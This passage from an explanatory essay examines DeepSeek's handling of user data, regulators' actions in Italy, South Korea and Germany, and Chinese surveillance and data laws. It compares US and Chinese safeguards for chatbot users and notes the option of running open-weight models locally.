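The block was still in force a year later. The Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), which cites the order without naming DeepSeek, describes the difficulty of delivering it. The Italian embassy in Beijing passed the order to China's foreign ministry but could not promise that Chinese authorities would cooperate. DeepSeek had evidently received it, because it kept its app out of Italian stores, but it maintained that it could not technically block access from Italy. That is hard to believe, since OpenAI blocked Italian users when the Garante acted against ChatGPT in 2023. Reuters' *Italy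 closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on ‘hallucination’ risks* (2026) reports that a separate Italian consumer protection case ended in April 2026, when DeepSeek promised to warn users more clearly about false answers. The closure of that case did not lift the block.

### South Korea's finding on transfers

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission produced the most specific evidence of where DeepSeek had sent users' data. It found that between 15 January and 15 February 2025 the company had sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling users or getting their consent. One of the Chinese companies was Volcano Engine, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It received the text of users' prompts.

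DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to fix security weaknesses and improve the service, and that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations. The commission thought sending the prompts was unnecessary. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, and the commission told it to delete what it had already sent.

Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported the commission's estimate that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. That may be too high. DeepSeek had about 50,000 users a day in South Korea, and multiplying that by 30 days gives 1.5 million, a calculation that would count each daily user 30 times.

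*DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) quotes a Korean official who acknowledged that ChatGPT also sends data abroad. DeepSeek's offence was doing so without disclosure or permission. The commission found that DeepSeek had transferred prompts to a second Chinese company, which could then have received a government demand for them. The finding does not show that the Chinese state obtained the prompts.

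The Korean case ended much better than Italy's. DeepSeek, which had suspended new downloads in February, published a Korean privacy policy, let users refuse to have their prompts used for training and returned to Korean app stores on 28 April. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* said DeepSeek had partly accepted the commission's recommendations. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025. Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated in Korea partly because the commission had a record of tough enforcement.

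### Germany's attempt to remove the app

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for sending it there. When DeepSeek did not comply, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She had decided against a fine because she could not enforce one in China, according to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*. The commissioner's *Jahresbericht 2025* records that Apple and Google refused to block the app and that she planned to file a complaint.

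The commissioner's legal argument is open to challenge. The EU restricts "transfers" of data to countries without equivalent protection, and she treated DeepSeek's flows of user data to China as unlawful transfers. Christakis and Raj point out that under European guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not transferring it in this sense. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says DeepSeek's service works this way, with no European company in between. The commissioner's objection to DeepSeek passing the data on to Chinese contractors is stronger.

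The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) said that Chinese authorities have "extensive access rights" to personal data held by Chinese companies. This is a judgement about Chinese law, and she gave no example of an agency using those rights against a DeepSeek user. The many bans on DeepSeek in government offices don't provide one either. Australia, for example, barred it from government devices because of security risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). A government can reasonably take that precaution without evidence of a leak.

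### What Chinese law requires

Critics of Chinese technology companies most often cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017. It obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret anything they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need. Article 28 lets the authorities detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing lawful intelligence work, or prosecute them if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 8, which critics cite less often, requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect human rights.

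The intelligence law does not mention chat records or set out a procedure for demanding them. Two other laws address such demands more directly. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run online services to give technical help to the police and state security agencies when they protect national security or investigate crimes. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those agencies need data for the same purposes. The agencies must first follow "strict approval procedures", but the law neither describes these nor requires a court's permission. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000.

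Under the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, the head of a city's state security bureau can authorize officers to collect a company's data in a spying investigation, so the agency that wants the data approves its own request.

The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese government's approval. If a Greek court wanted DeepSeek's records to find out who had seen a user's chats, DeepSeek could not lawfully supply them without that approval.

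### Whether a company could refuse

Scholars and lawyers disagree about how much the intelligence law changed. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued in 2017 that the law turned a largely defensive duty to help catch spies into a duty to help the state spy. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued in a 2018 declaration for Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, that the law's safeguards limit the duty to assist, and that Chinese law gives agencies no power to make a company plant secret access points in its equipment.

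Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the lawyers had answered the wrong question. In his view, the text does not show what the government can make a company do, because Chinese law does not reliably constrain the government and a company could not expect a court to protect it. Jeremy Daum, founder of the website China Law Translate, is also sceptical of the attention paid to Article 7 and titled his 2024 essay on the subject *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*.

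The words "in accordance with law" support a narrow reading of Article 7, under which an agency needs some other legal basis for a specific demand. For data stored in China, however, the Data Security Law provides that basis. The dispute over Article 7 therefore matters less for DeepSeek than it did for Huawei, whose critics were worried about equipment in other countries. An agency that wanted a DeepSeek user's chats would only have to ask a company in Hangzhou for records on Chinese servers.

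Chinese companies sometimes resist officials. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring agency backed by the central bank. But in 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and then made Ant reorganize. In 2021 Ant began sharing consumer credit data with the central bank. If two of China's most powerful companies could only delay a financial regulator, DeepSeek would probably not hold out for long against the Ministry of State Security. No Chinese company is publicly known to have defeated a state security demand for users' data in court.

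### American allegations and the evidence for them

The most detailed technical evidence came from researchers at the security company Feroot. They found disguised code on DeepSeek's login page connected to the computer systems of China Mobile, a state-owned company that the United States has barred from its market (Fortune, 2025). The code could send some login information to China Mobile. The researchers did not see this happen when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule it out for other users.

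In April 2025 the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party made a much stronger claim, that DeepSeek sends Americans' data directly to the Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. Code that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company, does not show that the Party receives users' conversations. The connection may also matter less than it seems, because DeepSeek openly stores the conversations in China, where agencies can demand them without China Mobile's help.

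In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the military and its suppliers, and that it shared user information and statistics with China's surveillance apparatus.

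Reuters could not verify the procurement figures. Even if they are right, they may show only that the military uses DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download without the company's help. The official said DeepSeek's support went beyond this and included technology services for military research institutes. That is plausible and would resemble what OpenAI and Google do openly for the Department of Defense. The allegation about user data is more serious for DeepSeek's users, but the official offered no public evidence for it. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

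China's foreign ministry responded to the Korean findings by saying that the government had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally and never would, according to a story reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This assurance is limited because it covers only illegal requests, and Chinese law allows agencies to demand a great deal of data.

The Chinese government's influence over DeepSeek is better documented than the government's access to users' chats. Rules issued in 2023 require public chatbots in China to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids or slants answers on subjects such as Taiwan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders in February 2025. Like Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board, these links do not show that a government has read users' chats.

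### The two systems compared

Suppose Elena, the accountant in Piraeus whom the NSA might target over Iranian oil, switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek. China buys most of Iran's oil exports, so its intelligence agencies might be interested in her too. This table compares the safeguards she would have in each country:

| Safeguard | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Court review | A judge approves warrants; a secret court approves Section 702 programmes but not each target | The laws on security demands require approval by officials, not a court |
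| Public reporting | Companies publish criminal requests and broad ranges for secret ones | DeepSeek has published no known figures |
| Contesting an order | Companies can go to court, sometimes only in secret | Companies can complain to officials; courts may not hear cases on defence or foreign affairs |
| Protection of foreigners | Warrants cover their chats in criminal cases; Section 702 allows targeting without suspicion | Privacy law covers their data in China, with wide exceptions for the state |

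American and Chinese companies differ most in whether they can openly resist their governments. Yahoo and Anthropic both fought the American government in court, and the public learned of both disputes, though in Yahoo's case only years later. A Chinese company that tried this would depend on courts that answer to the Communist Party. Because China's intelligence law also requires secrecy, outsiders might never learn that the company had objected.

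US secrecy narrows the gap between American and Chinese public reporting, because Elena could not learn from the ranges published for national security requests whether the NSA has her chats. But American companies do publish useful figures on ordinary criminal requests, and official reports have exposed abuses of Section 702. China has no comparable public record, so the lack of proven abuses involving DeepSeek is weak evidence that there have been none.

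Neither China nor the United States protects foreigners' data well from its own agencies. China's privacy law does not exclude foreigners, but it lets state agencies collect data without telling the person if notice would hinder their work. The United States gives somewhat more protection to people in the EU and some other places, who can have complaints reviewed by the Data Protection Review Court, a special body created by a 2022 executive order. The court can order agencies to correct violations, but it won't tell people whether they were spied on, and a president could abolish it.

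The risk also depends on what a government could do to the user. Ruth Kessler, the nurse in Ohio, probably has more to fear from American police than from Chinese intelligence, because only the police can search her house or charge her brother. But if a Chinese student at a university in Ohio used DeepSeek to draft an article criticizing Xi, Chinese officials could question his parents or arrest him when he went home. American safeguards are much better overall, but they don't make an American chatbot the safer choice for every user or for all information.

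### Running the model locally

Users can avoid choosing between the two governments by running an AI model on their own computer. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and BGR explained that a user who installs one locally sends no chats to DeepSeek's servers. The largest versions need far more powerful hardware than a laptop, but smaller ones run on ordinary machines.

Who receives a user's chats with a DeepSeek model depends on whose servers run it. If an American cloud company runs the model on its own servers, that company receives the prompts and must answer American legal demands. If a developer builds an app on DeepSeek's online platform, the prompts go to DeepSeek, although its policy leaves the developer to explain to users how their data is handled. Elena could keep her questions about the shipping accounts from both DeepSeek and the cloud company by running a small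 model on a computer in her office, though the Greek police could still seize the computer.
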